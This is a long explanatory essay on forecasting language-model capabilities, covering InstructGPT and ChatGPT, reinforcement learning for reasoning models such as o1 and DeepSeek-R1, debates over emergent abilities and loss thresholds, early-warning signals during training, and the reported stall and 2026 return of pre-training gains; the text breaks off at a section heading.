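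Most of this was probably a gain in access to abilities that GPT-3 already had. A model with less than a hundredth of the parameters is very unlikely to have contained more knowledge than GPT-3, so people must have preferred its answers because they followed the request. Giving GPT-3 a few-shot prompt cut InstructGPT's win rate from 85% to 71%, or from about 5.7 wins per loss to 2.4, which shows that better prompting alone could recover a good part of the difference. The extra training took little compute, at 60 petaflop/s-days for the largest model compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's pre-training. (A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for one day.) InstructGPT also did worse than GPT-3 on a few standard tests, including some reading comprehension and translation tests, which would be odd if feedback had raised ability in general.

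Still, 71% is a clear win, and InstructGPT followed explicit constraints more reliably. A user who needs a summary of exactly three sentences gains nothing from a model that could produce one if somebody found the right prompt. The distinction between new abilities and better access to existing ones matters more for forecasting than for use, because researchers could in principle find existing abilities by trying harder to draw them out.

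ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, applied similar training to conversation. It started from a newer model, GPT-3.5, whose pre-training had included a lot of computer code, so feedback was not the only improvement since GPT-3. ChatGPT was also free and ran in a web browser. A widely quoted estimate put it at 100 million monthly users within about two months.

OpenAI had seen the technical direction early. Brown and colleagues wrote in the GPT-3 paper that pure text prediction would probably run into limits, and listed learning the objective from humans and fine-tuning with reinforcement learning among the promising remedies. Researchers had published the basic method in 2017 and already used it to train models to summarise text. InstructGPT became available to OpenAI's customers in January 2022, ten months before the public took much notice.

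Hardly anyone expected ChatGPT to become so popular. In May 2022 Branwen predicted that InstructGPT would keep improving, but that the large technology companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give users direct access to powerful models. A note added later to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* calls the second prediction its most important error. It adds that no one inside or outside OpenAI had realised how popular a somewhat better InstructGPT with a convenient interface would be. ChatGPT is therefore a much better example of a surge in use than of a jump in capability. The surge still affected later capability, because it led competitors to put far more effort into language models.

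### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

The third change began with prompting. Early in 2022, researchers found that a large model solved more arithmetic and logic problems if the examples in its prompt included the intermediate steps. A few months later, others got a similar effect by adding "Let's think step by step" before the answer. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, first posted in 2021 and since updated, presents both as ways to draw reasoning out of an existing model. Also in 2022, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues showed in *STaR* that a model could learn from solutions it had written out itself. They kept the solutions that reached the right answer and fine-tuned the model on them.

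OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 but published few details of its training. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, explained its own method when it released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. The central loop is short:

1. Take a problem with a known answer, and have the model write a group of attempts, each with its full chain of thought.
2. Let a program check the final answers, giving 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one.
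3. Subtract the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divide by the standard deviation.
4. Make every token of the above-average attempts more likely and every token of the others less likely, while limiting the size of the change.
5. Repeat with new problems and the updated model.

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct attempt gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, its weight rises to +3.87, so the loop reinforces rare successes more strongly. If all 16 attempts are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

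This last case may help explain the timing. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 1.6% chance of at least one success in a group of 16 attempts, compared with 95% for a model that solves it once in six. Reinforcement learning on hard problems therefore becomes practical fairly suddenly, even if base models improve smoothly.

The AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, suits this kind of training and testing well. Each contest has 15 questions, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can check it and a blind guess is almost never right. The table gives the average scores the two companies reported on the 2024 contest, with one attempt per question.

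| Model | Training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI's general model of May 2024 | 12% |
| o1 | Reinforcement learning on chains of thought | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, at the start | Base model only | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, at the end | The loop above, with no worked examples | 71.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Worked examples, then reinforcement learning | 79.8% |

The preview version of o1 that users could try in September scored lower, at about 45%. R1-Zero is the more informative case, because DeepSeek tested the same model before and after training. DeepSeek did not show it how to reason at length, but its chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands as training went on. It also began to recheck its working and try other approaches, since attempts that did so were more often correct.

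All the main ingredients were public well before o1: written reasoning, answers that a program can check, training on a model's own successes, and reinforcement learning for language models. Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* describes the shift as pushing 10 or 100 times harder on chain of thought, which already looked promising. But many researchers expected a more complicated recipe. The favoured approach used process reward models, which grade each step of a solution instead of only the final answer, though simpler methods turned out to scale better.

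Forecasts from the period show how hard it was to judge the size of the effect. In November 2021, just before the first work on chain-of-thought prompting, nostalgebraist's *larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that larger models would remain weak at abstract reasoning relative to their other abilities, and that "little will come of it". Half a year later, Branwen's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* noted that written reasoning was already producing striking gains. It also suggested that models might soon improve abruptly at mathematics, because they were getting better at code, reasoning and search at once. This was a good guess, but Branwen qualified it with a "perhaps" and tied it mainly to automated theorem proving. Neither forecast predicted a gain as large as a rise from 12% to 74% on a contest.

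Specialists recognised this step faster than the earlier ones. OpenAI presented o1 as the start of a new series and restarted its numbering at 1. Around the end of 2024, while news reports suggested that gains from pre-training had stalled, *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), described o1 as a new paradigm. In December OpenAI announced a successor, o3, which scored 96.7% on the same contest. This second large gain within months was better evidence of a new trend than o1 alone, and the acceleration that Epoch AI later measured supports that conclusion. The wider public mostly learned about reasoning models from DeepSeek-R1, which anyone could download and whose reasoning anyone could read.

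### Does reinforcement learning create abilities?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asked a sharper version of the question raised by InstructGPT, whether RLVR had given models any reasoning ability that their base models lacked. It allowed many attempts per problem instead of one and calculated pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

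An invented example shows why the number of attempts matters. In a set of 100 problems, a base model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of 80 problems and no chance of solving the other 20. After reinforcement learning, the model has a 90% chance per attempt of solving each of 60 problems and no chance of solving the other 40.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
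|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 54% |
| 10 | 32% | 60% |
| 128 | 80% | 60% |

The trained model looks far more able than the base model when each gets one attempt at a problem, but the base model solves more problems when each gets 128 attempts. This is because training made the model reliable on some problems but left it unable to solve others that it used to solve occasionally.

Yue and colleagues found this crossing in real models across several model families and training algorithms, in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The base models also gave fairly high probabilities to the trained models' reasoning, which suggests that training had mostly made existing lines of reasoning more common. Distillation, in which a model learns from the written solutions of a stronger one, did add new patterns. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced DeepSeek's group-based training, had similarly reported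 that reinforcement learning improved the answer that most attempts agreed on, but not the chance that at least one attempt was right.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect a limited effect. A right-or-wrong reward gives at most one bit of information per attempt, even if the attempt runs to 10,000 tokens, while pre-training gives the model a target at every token. One bit may be enough to choose between strategies the model already has, but it is not much information for learning a new one.

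In the many-samples test, a base model may get credit for answers it guessed rather than derived. A thousand random guesses at an AIME question would include the right number about 63% of the time. But luck can't fully explain why the curves cross, because they also cross on coding problems, where a guess will rarely pass a set of tests.

A more serious objection is that the training runs may have been too short. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. On some tasks the original model failed on every attempt and the trained model succeeded, in some cases almost every time. The gains were largest where the original model had been weakest. On some mathematics tests, where the original model was already strong, training barely improved or even reduced its ability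 to solve a problem at least once in many attempts, much as Yue and colleagues would expect. The starting model was small and had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the result does not transfer directly to large base models.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that reinforcement learning can improve a model beyond what its base model can do, provided that the training follows a curriculum. This is plausible because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, so if it starts with the hardest problems, it will never learn to solve them. If it starts with easier ones, it may improve enough to succeed occasionally at the next level, and training can then reinforce those successes.

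Part of the dispute is about what it means for a solution to be "already in" a base model. In a trivial sense every solution is, because the model gives every possible text some probability above zero. It is more useful to ask how often the solution appears, and small improvements in reliability can change that enormously. Suppose a task has 200 steps and the base model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will complete the task less than once in 10^19 attempts, so nobody would ever see it succeed. If training raises the success rate per step to 99%, without teaching the model any new kind of step, the model will complete the task 13% of the time.

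Yue and colleagues' conclusion is well supported for fairly short training on problems that the base model sometimes solves. It doesn't hold as a general limit, given the results of longer training, and it matters least for long tasks. Pre-training still strongly influences where reinforcement learning can begin, which is consistent with Pachocki's view that later methods draw on intelligence that is already there. Kaplan's view that reinforcement learning teaches models to do new things fits long tasks better.

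### What people foresaw

| | GPT-3 | InstructGPT and ChatGPT | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | A minority expected scaling to keep working | OpenAI named human feedback in 2020 | Many researchers were working on it from 2022 |
| Timing | Depended on one company's willingness to pay | Customers had the method ten months before the public noticed | No precise public forecast |
| Size | Accurate for loss, not for task scores | Almost nobody expected the popularity | Far larger than most outsiders expected |
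| Specific abilities | In-context learning was a hypothesis, arithmetic a surprise | Following instructions was the purpose of the training | Mathematics and code were natural targets, self-checking was not |

Forecasters did best at predicting direction, but the comparison overstates their skill. Researchers name so many ideas that it is easy to find someone who named the right one in advance. Brown and colleagues' list of promising directions also included training on images, models that read text in both directions, and compressing large models into small ones. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* predicted general-purpose agents that would control robots and fill in spreadsheets within two years, as well as at least one shift that nobody had asked for. A reader in 2020 or 2022 could have learned from these lists what to watch, but not which item would matter most. Forecasting tournaments avoid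 this problem by making people commit to dates and numbers beforehand.

Timing depended heavily on decisions inside companies. Some OpenAI staff knew in early 2020 that a model a hundred times larger than GPT-2 was in training, and some saw o1's scores in 2024 before the announcement. Outsiders had to rely on published papers and, for o1, rumours. This part of the uncertainty came from secrecy, so disclosure could reduce it.

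Even people close to the work found the size of a step hard to judge, except for loss, which had a tested scaling law. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer pointed out to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that no equivalent is publicly known for reinforcement learning. Amodei replied that his hypothesis had not changed since 2017, when he wrote "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", a document that was not specifically about language models. Because this belief in computing power is general, a person can hold it through several changes of method, but cannot use it to predict the size of any particular gain.

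Specific abilities were easier to anticipate when developers trained for them directly. OpenAI rewarded helpful responses and got a model that followed instructions. OpenAI and DeepSeek rewarded correct answers in mathematics and code, and scores in those areas rose most. Pre-training rewards predicting human writing of all kinds, so forecasters had no list of target abilities to work from. As a result, GPT-3's mixture of successes and failures was the most surprising of the three.

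## Why new abilities can appear abruptly while loss falls smoothly

GPT-3 went from very poor to perfect at two-digit addition over a few model sizes, while its loss followed a smooth curve. Researchers disagree about why this happens. Some blame the scoring, which can make gradual improvement look sudden. Others think certain abilities start to develop only once the loss is low enough, or that a network really does acquire some skills within a short stretch of training. The correct explanation determines what forecasters should measure in advance.

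### Abilities that smaller models lack

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger models do. Scores on tests of such an ability stay near random guessing up to some model size, then rise well above it. They concluded that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores could not have predicted the rise. They collected dozens of examples from earlier work.

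| Ability | Model family | Parameters when it appeared | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Beating chance on MMLU's 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Choosing true answers over common falsehoods | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Gaining from a chain of thought on maths problems | LaMDA (Google) | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
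| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

The last row shows how easily researchers can misread a model's failure. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on this test when given one example in its prompt. Brown and colleagues suspected that this was because GPT-3 reads text in only one direction, and suggested training a model that reads in both. But PaLM, which also reads in one direction, passed the test once Google had scaled it up far enough.

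The sizes in the table are not fixed requirements. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance although the larger GPT-3 and LaMDA did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in design may explain this. The jumps may also look steeper than they are because each family contains few models. GPT-3 has no version between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so even a gradual improvement in that range would look like a single step.

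### The objection that scoring creates the jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a task has 50 steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and mistakes are independent. If only a perfect answer counts, the model succeeds with probability p^50. The loss per step is −ln p, so the success rate equals e^(−50 × loss).

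| Accuracy per step | Loss per step | Average number of wrong steps | Whole task correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 10 | 0.001% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.5 | 61% |

The number of wrong steps falls steadily as the model improves, but the success rate stays close to zero and then rises sharply. A small test makes the rise look even more abrupt. A model with a true success rate of 0.5% has about a 60% chance of scoring zero on 100 problems, so researchers could easily conclude that it lacks the ability.

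Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models of four sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, improvement was smooth. When they gave credit only for fully correct answers but used many more problems, even the small models scored above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match with the target text and the other giving credit only when the model ranks the correct option first. They then produced similar jumps in image models, for example by counting a network as successful only if it classified every image in a set correctly.

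Chance may also account for some of the claims. BIG-Bench had at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about 10 model families, which makes roughly 88,000 combinations in which a researcher might notice a jump.

Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. The paper concludes more narrowly that some of the earlier claims of emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and that language models may still have such abilities.

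Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer fell even among small models whose scores were flat. But they thought strict marking did not fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occur in multiple-choice tests, where a model makes only one choice, so errors cannot accumulate.

Multiple-choice scores have a different complication, which *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* traces to the probability that a model gives to the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 2% and the best wrong one 4%. A better model gives them 20% and 25%, and a still better one 30% and 28%. The probability of the correct option rises tenfold in the first improvement, but the model still answers wrong. It answers correctly only after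 the second, much smaller improvement. Predicting the score therefore requires knowing how the probabilities of all the options change, and the loss on the correct answer covers only one of them.

### Does smoother scoring solve the problem?

People usually care about whole tasks. A program that crashes at step 46 may be useless even if the first 45 steps were right, and a dangerous plan with one fatal error may be harmless. Snell, Wallace and colleagues made the same point about policy in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), noting that the measure policymakers care about most may be inherently all-or-nothing. In the 50-step example, raising per-step accuracy from 0.95 to 0.99 takes the model from failing almost every time to succeeding more often than not. Anyone preparing for the model's abilities would have to plan for that change, even if it could be called an artefact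 of the metric.

Still, the objection is useful to forecasters, who can forecast the accuracy per step and then calculate the success rate from it. But this calculation magnifies small errors. If the forecast accuracy is 0.97, give or take 0.02, the predicted success rate is 22%, with a range of 8% to 61%.

Real errors are not independent either. A model that checks its work may notice a mistake and fix it. If a model with 0.95 accuracy per step learned to repair half its errors, its effective accuracy would rise to 0.975, and it would complete 28% of the tasks instead of 8%. Reasoning models acquired this self-checking during reinforcement learning, so a forecast based on the base model's accuracy per step would have been too low.

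The calculation also requires someone to choose the task and divide it into steps beforehand. That is easy for addition but hard for an ability that no one has thought to test.

### Thresholds of loss

Another possibility is that researchers were using the wrong measure of scale, since loss depends on the amount of training text as well as model size. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) therefore compared abilities with loss directly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same text collection with the same tokenizer and basic design, and tested them on 12 English and Chinese benchmarks.

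Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight benchmarks, including general knowledge and reading comprehension, scores improved from the beginning as the loss fell. On the other four, two sets of exams and two of mathematical word problems, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2 and then began to climb. Du and colleagues proposed to redefine an emergent ability as one that models with a higher loss lack and models with a lower loss have:

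score above chance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

L is the loss, η is the threshold, and f is a function that rises as L falls. This describes a sudden change in slope more than a jump, because the scores climbed gradually once they began to rise.

Du and colleagues tested whether strict scoring caused the corner in the performance curve. On the two exam benchmarks, they replaced the usual score with the probability the model gave to the correct option, and the corner remained. They also tried the Brier score, the smooth measure that Schaeffer and colleagues had used on LaMDA. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. On four-option questions, a model that always gives 100% to option A averages 1.5, while one that gives 25% to every option scores 0.75. The score can therefore fall smoothly from 1.5 to 0.75 because a model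 has become less overconfident, even if it has learned nothing about the questions. On the exams, the Brier score dropped below 0.75 only after the loss had passed the threshold.

This is good evidence that the corner is real for multiple-choice exams. The English exam, MMLU, has about 14,000 questions, so even a one-percentage-point gain over guessing would have been visible. The evidence is weaker for the word problems, because Du and colleagues did not repeat the check there. Those problems also have several steps and a single final answer, so strict marking would produce a false threshold.

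In the same year, Huang and colleagues reported a near-linear relation between compression and benchmark scores. This is compatible with a threshold, because the models they tested were already capable and covered only the sloping part of the curve. The relation also depended on how well the compressed text matched the subject of the test. Mathematics scores had a correlation of −0.95 with compression of mathematical papers, but only −0.62 with compression of ordinary web pages. Loss on related text is therefore a much better guide to a specialised ability than a single overall loss.

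Neither result lets a forecaster list future thresholds. The loss value of 2.2 applies to one tokenizer and one collection of text, and the researchers found it after their models had crossed it. Du and colleagues warn that further thresholds at lower losses are not guaranteed. Both studies looked at base models, but later training can change scores greatly without lowering pre-training loss further, as it did for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. OpenAI nevertheless returned to the idea in 2026, linking certain abilities to particular values of its own models' loss.

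### Abilities that arrive at random

Comparing finished models cannot show when each one learned a skill. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, instead examined models during training. They studied five sizes of Pythia, a family of public models with checkpoints, which are copies saved at many points in training. The sizes ranged from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and each was trained ten times from different random starting parameters.

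In one task, the model read a string of tokens, then the same string again without its last token, and had to supply that token. Every run with 160 million or 410 million parameters eventually learned this, but some runs of smaller models never did. Runs of the same size learned it at widely different points in training, and the larger models learned it earlier on average. In a typical run, the probability of the correct token stayed close to zero for thousands of steps, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next, at most 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000.

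Baherwani and colleagues traced the leap to attention heads, the parts of a network that bring in information from earlier tokens. At each position, a head assigns weights that add up to 1 across the tokens so far. The pattern is sparse if a few tokens receive nearly all the weight. Completing the string takes at least two kinds of head. One attends to the previous token, so that each position stores a record of the token before it. Another uses that record to find the token that followed the current one in the first string, and copies it. Neither is much use for this task without the other, which may partly explain why progress is invisible for so long.

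To test whether these patterns caused the ability, Baherwani and colleagues transplanted them:

1. They took the first checkpoint that could do the task and the one just before it, which could not.
2. They ran both on the same text and recorded how each head in the later checkpoint distributed its attention.
3. They ran the earlier checkpoint again, replaced the attention pattern of one head with the later version, and left everything else unchanged.
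4. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the correct token, then replaced the patterns of up to 16 of the best ones together.

The patched checkpoint recovered most of the later one's performance, so the earlier network evidently lacked little besides the right attention patterns. The method gave similar results on three other tasks, including continuing a numbered list and working out which of two people in a sentence received something. But it brought the ability forward by only one checkpoint. It can help explain an ability but can't predict one, because it uses attention patterns from a model that has already learned the task.

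Artificial tasks showed why some patterns take so long to find. In one, a model read 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more, each of which depended on whether the number of ones among three particular input bits was odd or even. The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped suddenly each time the model discovered a new set of three bits. Different runs found the sets in different orders. With 32 bits instead of 16, the models made almost no progress in 10,000 steps except on the simplest patterns. When Baherwani and colleagues nudged the attention weights towards the right bits, learning became smooth and almost immediate.

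More attention heads also helped, even when each head was very small. Baherwani and colleagues suspect that each head searches for useful patterns on its own, so more heads give a model more chances to find the right one. This would explain why larger models learn skills sooner and more reliably, though they tested this only on the artificial tasks.

These results partly answer Schaeffer and colleagues, because the probability of the correct token is a continuous measure. But probability is an exponential function of loss, so it can hide steady progress. If the loss on a token falls steadily from 12 to 6, the probability rises from 0.0006% to 0.25%, a change too small to see on an ordinary graph. The artificial tasks are stronger evidence, because the loss itself dropped abruptly. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also supports abrupt change,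 reporting that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed at the same moment in training.

A model can learn individual skills suddenly while its overall loss falls smoothly. If it acquires 10,000 separate skills, and each one reduces the average loss by 0.0001, no single step will be visible in the loss curve, although together they lower the loss by 1. Earlier researchers proposed this account to explain scaling laws, and Baherwani and colleagues think their results support it. If it is right, a smooth loss curve is not evidence that the underlying learning is smooth.

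Training runs of the same size can produce models with different skills, which is the most awkward finding for forecasters. Suppose a skill appears in three out of ten small models and in all ten large ones. A company that trains one model of each size has a 70% chance of seeing the skill jump from absent to present, and a 30% chance of seeing no jump. Leading developers do not train their largest models ten times to check how often a skill appears. However, Baherwani and colleagues studied only elementary skills in models with fewer than a billion parameters, and they say it is an open question whether more sophisticated abilities behave the same way.

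### Warnings during a training run

Even when an ability appears at a random time, that time may be predictable once a run has begun. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small transformers, the type of network used in nearly all language models, on an artificial language. Each had two layers, and they differed only in their random starting points. Howe tried to forecast when each would learn induction, the ability to recognise a repeated sequence and continue it. As in the string task, induction depends on a head that attends to the previous token, so Howe used the formation of that head as an early sign.

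The 30 models learned induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The warnings came in almost the same order as the ability appeared, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (a perfect match would be 1). The median warning came 975 steps ahead, or about 15% of the steps needed to learn induction. Howe calibrated the method on half the runs, then predicted a 300-step window for each of the other 15, and all 15 fell inside it. A forecaster who knew only the earlier runs would have needed a window about six times as wide.

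A sharp drop in training loss gave the same ranking, but it came a median of only 50 steps ahead, by which point the ability was already emerging. Partial success at copying didn't help predict the timing. At least in this case, researchers could get a warning from inside the network that they couldn't get from its outputs.

An early warning is only useful if it doesn't also go off when no new ability follows. Howe trained some models that could not learn induction, either because their language contained no repetition or because they had a single layer, and these produced no false alarms. Howe then designed a harder test with a new language in which attending to the previous token was useful for another reason, so the warning head would form even in models that could not learn induction. The warning went off in all ten of those models. A combined signal, which also required some improvement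 in copying, produced no false alarms and gave a median lead of 1,900 steps in the models that did learn induction.

Halving the learning rate also more than doubled the 975-step lead between the warning and the ability. Across 80 runs, the ability appeared at about 1.19 times the step number of the warning. Howe recorded this rule before testing it at a new learning rate, where it held in all five runs. If the ratio held for a large model that was going to acquire an ability on day 45 of training, the warning would come on about day 38. A week's notice would give a developer time to prepare tests or pause training, but it would come too late to inform the decision to fund the run.

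Howe's results are consistent with those of Baherwani and colleagues, because a run's internal state may reveal when an ability will appear even if the run's size and training recipe do not. Size and recipe also seem to predict the timing better for some abilities than for others. In five public Pythia runs of different sizes, Howe found that induction had appeared by the same checkpoint, after about 2.1 billion tokens, probably because the runs shared a batch size and text length. Both studies are limited to small models and simple skills. Howe acknowledges that most of the abilities people worry about have no known precursor, and that large developers have neither dozens of comparable runs to calibrate a warning nor blocked models to test it for false alarms.

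### Forecasts from smaller models

Developers want to know what a model will be able to do before they pay to train it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known successful forecast. The company fitted a scaling law to small models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, and without using any partial results from it, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on the company's internal code with high accuracy.

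It also forecast results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI did not extend the ordinary score. It used the logarithm of the pass rate, the share of attempts that solve a problem, and assumed that its average would follow a power law:

−average of ln(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

C is the computing power, and α and k are positive constants fitted to the small models' results. Suppose k is 0.2 and the left side is 2.3 for a small model, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 10%. With a thousand times the computing power, the left side falls to 0.58 and the typical pass rate rises to 56%, a very large gain that is predictable from a smooth law.

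OpenAI divided all but the 15 hardest problems into six groups by difficulty and recorded its predictions before training ended. It reports that the predictions were very accurate for one group and almost as good for most of the others, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. But the method could include only problems that every model in the comparison solved at least once in a large number of attempts, which excluded any ability the small models showed no trace of.

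OpenAI gave an example of what such forecasts can miss. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had become worse at this as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extrapolating from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

Snell and colleagues tackled the harder case, in which every available model is still guessing. They found that fine-tuning a model on a task makes the ability appear at a higher loss, that is, in a weaker model. The more examples they used, the earlier it appeared. They could therefore fine-tune weak models on different amounts of data, record where the ability appeared each time, and extend the pattern back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt:

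E(D) = k(ln D)^a + C

E is the loss at which the ability appears, D is the number of examples, and k, a and C are fitted constants, unrelated to those in OpenAI's formula.

Snell and colleagues fitted their method to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked its predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss threshold was within 0.1 of the true one. On MMLU and a set of mathematical word problems, the method worked for models trained with up to about four times as much computing power, but on the other two benchmarks the limit was only about twice as much. They also tried a harder coding benchmark, on which even the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, scored close to zero. They predicted that the ability would appear at around 325 billion parameters, but nobody has trained the model that would test this.

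An error of 0.1 in the loss may also matter more for larger models. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a hundredfold increase in computing power at the top of their range lowers the loss by only about 0.11. A threshold forecast that is off by 0.1 there could therefore be off by a factor of nearly 100 in the computing power needed.

Developers can therefore forecast loss well, and they can forecast the score on a familiar test fairly well once small models show some success. Researchers can sometimes forecast an ability that is still absent if they have a suitable set of examples or know an internal precursor. All of these methods start with an ability that someone has already named, and forecasters do not yet have a method for abilities that no one has thought to test. Wei and colleagues pointed out that pre-training does not explicitly include the tasks people later give a model in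 a prompt, so nobody knows the full range of what even a finished model can do.

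## The reported end of gains from pre-training and their return in 2026

A forecast based on loss is useful only while developers keep making better base models. Towards the end of 2024, many people in the industry came to believe that base models had almost stopped improving, and that further progress would have to come from reasoning models and other post-training. According to loss figures that OpenAI published two years later, most of its base models had improved very little between 2023 and the end of 2025, but rapid improvement began early in 2026.

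### The case that pre-training was finished

The first reports concerned disappointing training runs. In November 2024 The Information wrote that Orion, a model OpenAI was still developing, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar problems at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another AI company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. He predicted in a talk at the NeurIPS conference that December that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". He argued that chips and data centres keep improving, but there is only one internet, and developers are using up its text like a fossil fuel.

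Text is limited, but the limit was further off than the comparison suggests. The two largest training sets of disclosed size contained 15 and 18 trillion tokens. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, 18 trillion tokens is about right for a run of 10^26 operations, roughly the scale that the leading developers were then approaching. A rough outside estimate put the usable text on the web at 50 trillion tokens or more, and experiments with smaller models suggest that developers can train on the same text about five times with little penalty. That would be equivalent to 250 trillion tokens, enough for a run of nearly 2 × 10^28 operations. If these estimates are even roughly right, training runs could have grown more than a hundredfold before text ran short.

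News reports also tended to conflate two problems. Loss might have fallen less than the scaling law predicts, which would have meant that something was wrong with the method or with particular training runs. Or loss might have fallen as predicted without making the models noticeably more useful. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, an increase from 10^25 to 10^26 operations lowers the loss by less than 0.05, so a company could spend ten times as much, get the loss it expected and still be disappointed with the model.

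Many people disagreed at the time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on social media in November 2024 that there was no wall, and CFG argued the same at greater length. Some outsiders pointed out that nobody had yet trained a model at a vastly larger scale, because the first data-centre campuses to draw a gigawatt of power for a single AI company would not be complete until 2026. Raschka said repeatedly in 2025 that pre-training was "not plateauing, but it's boring", since RLVR and the software around the models were getting most of the attention. In November 2025 Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of Google's Gemini project, attributed much of Gemini 3's improvement to better pre-training. If Google was making large gains while OpenAI's base models hardly changed, the stall may have been a problem at OpenAI more than a limit of pre-training.

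### The short life of GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 and described it as its largest model so far. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who had early access, said each increase of 0.5 in OpenAI's version numbers meant about ten times the pre-training compute. He found everything a little better than in GPT-4 but had trouble pointing to specific examples.

GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model, and it came out after o1, which was. It solved about 37% of the AIME problems, compared with 74% for o1. It cost $75 per million input tokens, 30 times the price of GPT-4o. In April OpenAI told developers that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API in July, because the newer GPT-4.1 did similar work at a much lower cost. In August, little more than five months after GPT-4.5's release, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT, replacing GPT-4.5 and four other models.

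The people who trained GPT-4.5 were more positive. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, they thought of pre-training as compression and preferred to measure progress by loss rather than benchmark scores. They expected even small improvements in loss to produce disproportionately large changes in what a model can do. This was a reasonable hope after GPT-3, but a lower loss didn't help customers much if a cheaper model with a weaker base solved more of their problems.

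The figures OpenAI released in 2026 support the team on the narrower point that the larger run produced a better predictor. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4.5's loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, while OpenAI's other base models between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 barely improved on GPT-4. GPT-4.5 was therefore about a year ahead of OpenAI's regular models in prediction. But the expectation that a better predictor would be worth its price proved wrong at a time when reinforcement learning on a smaller model offered more.

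### OpenAI's loss figures

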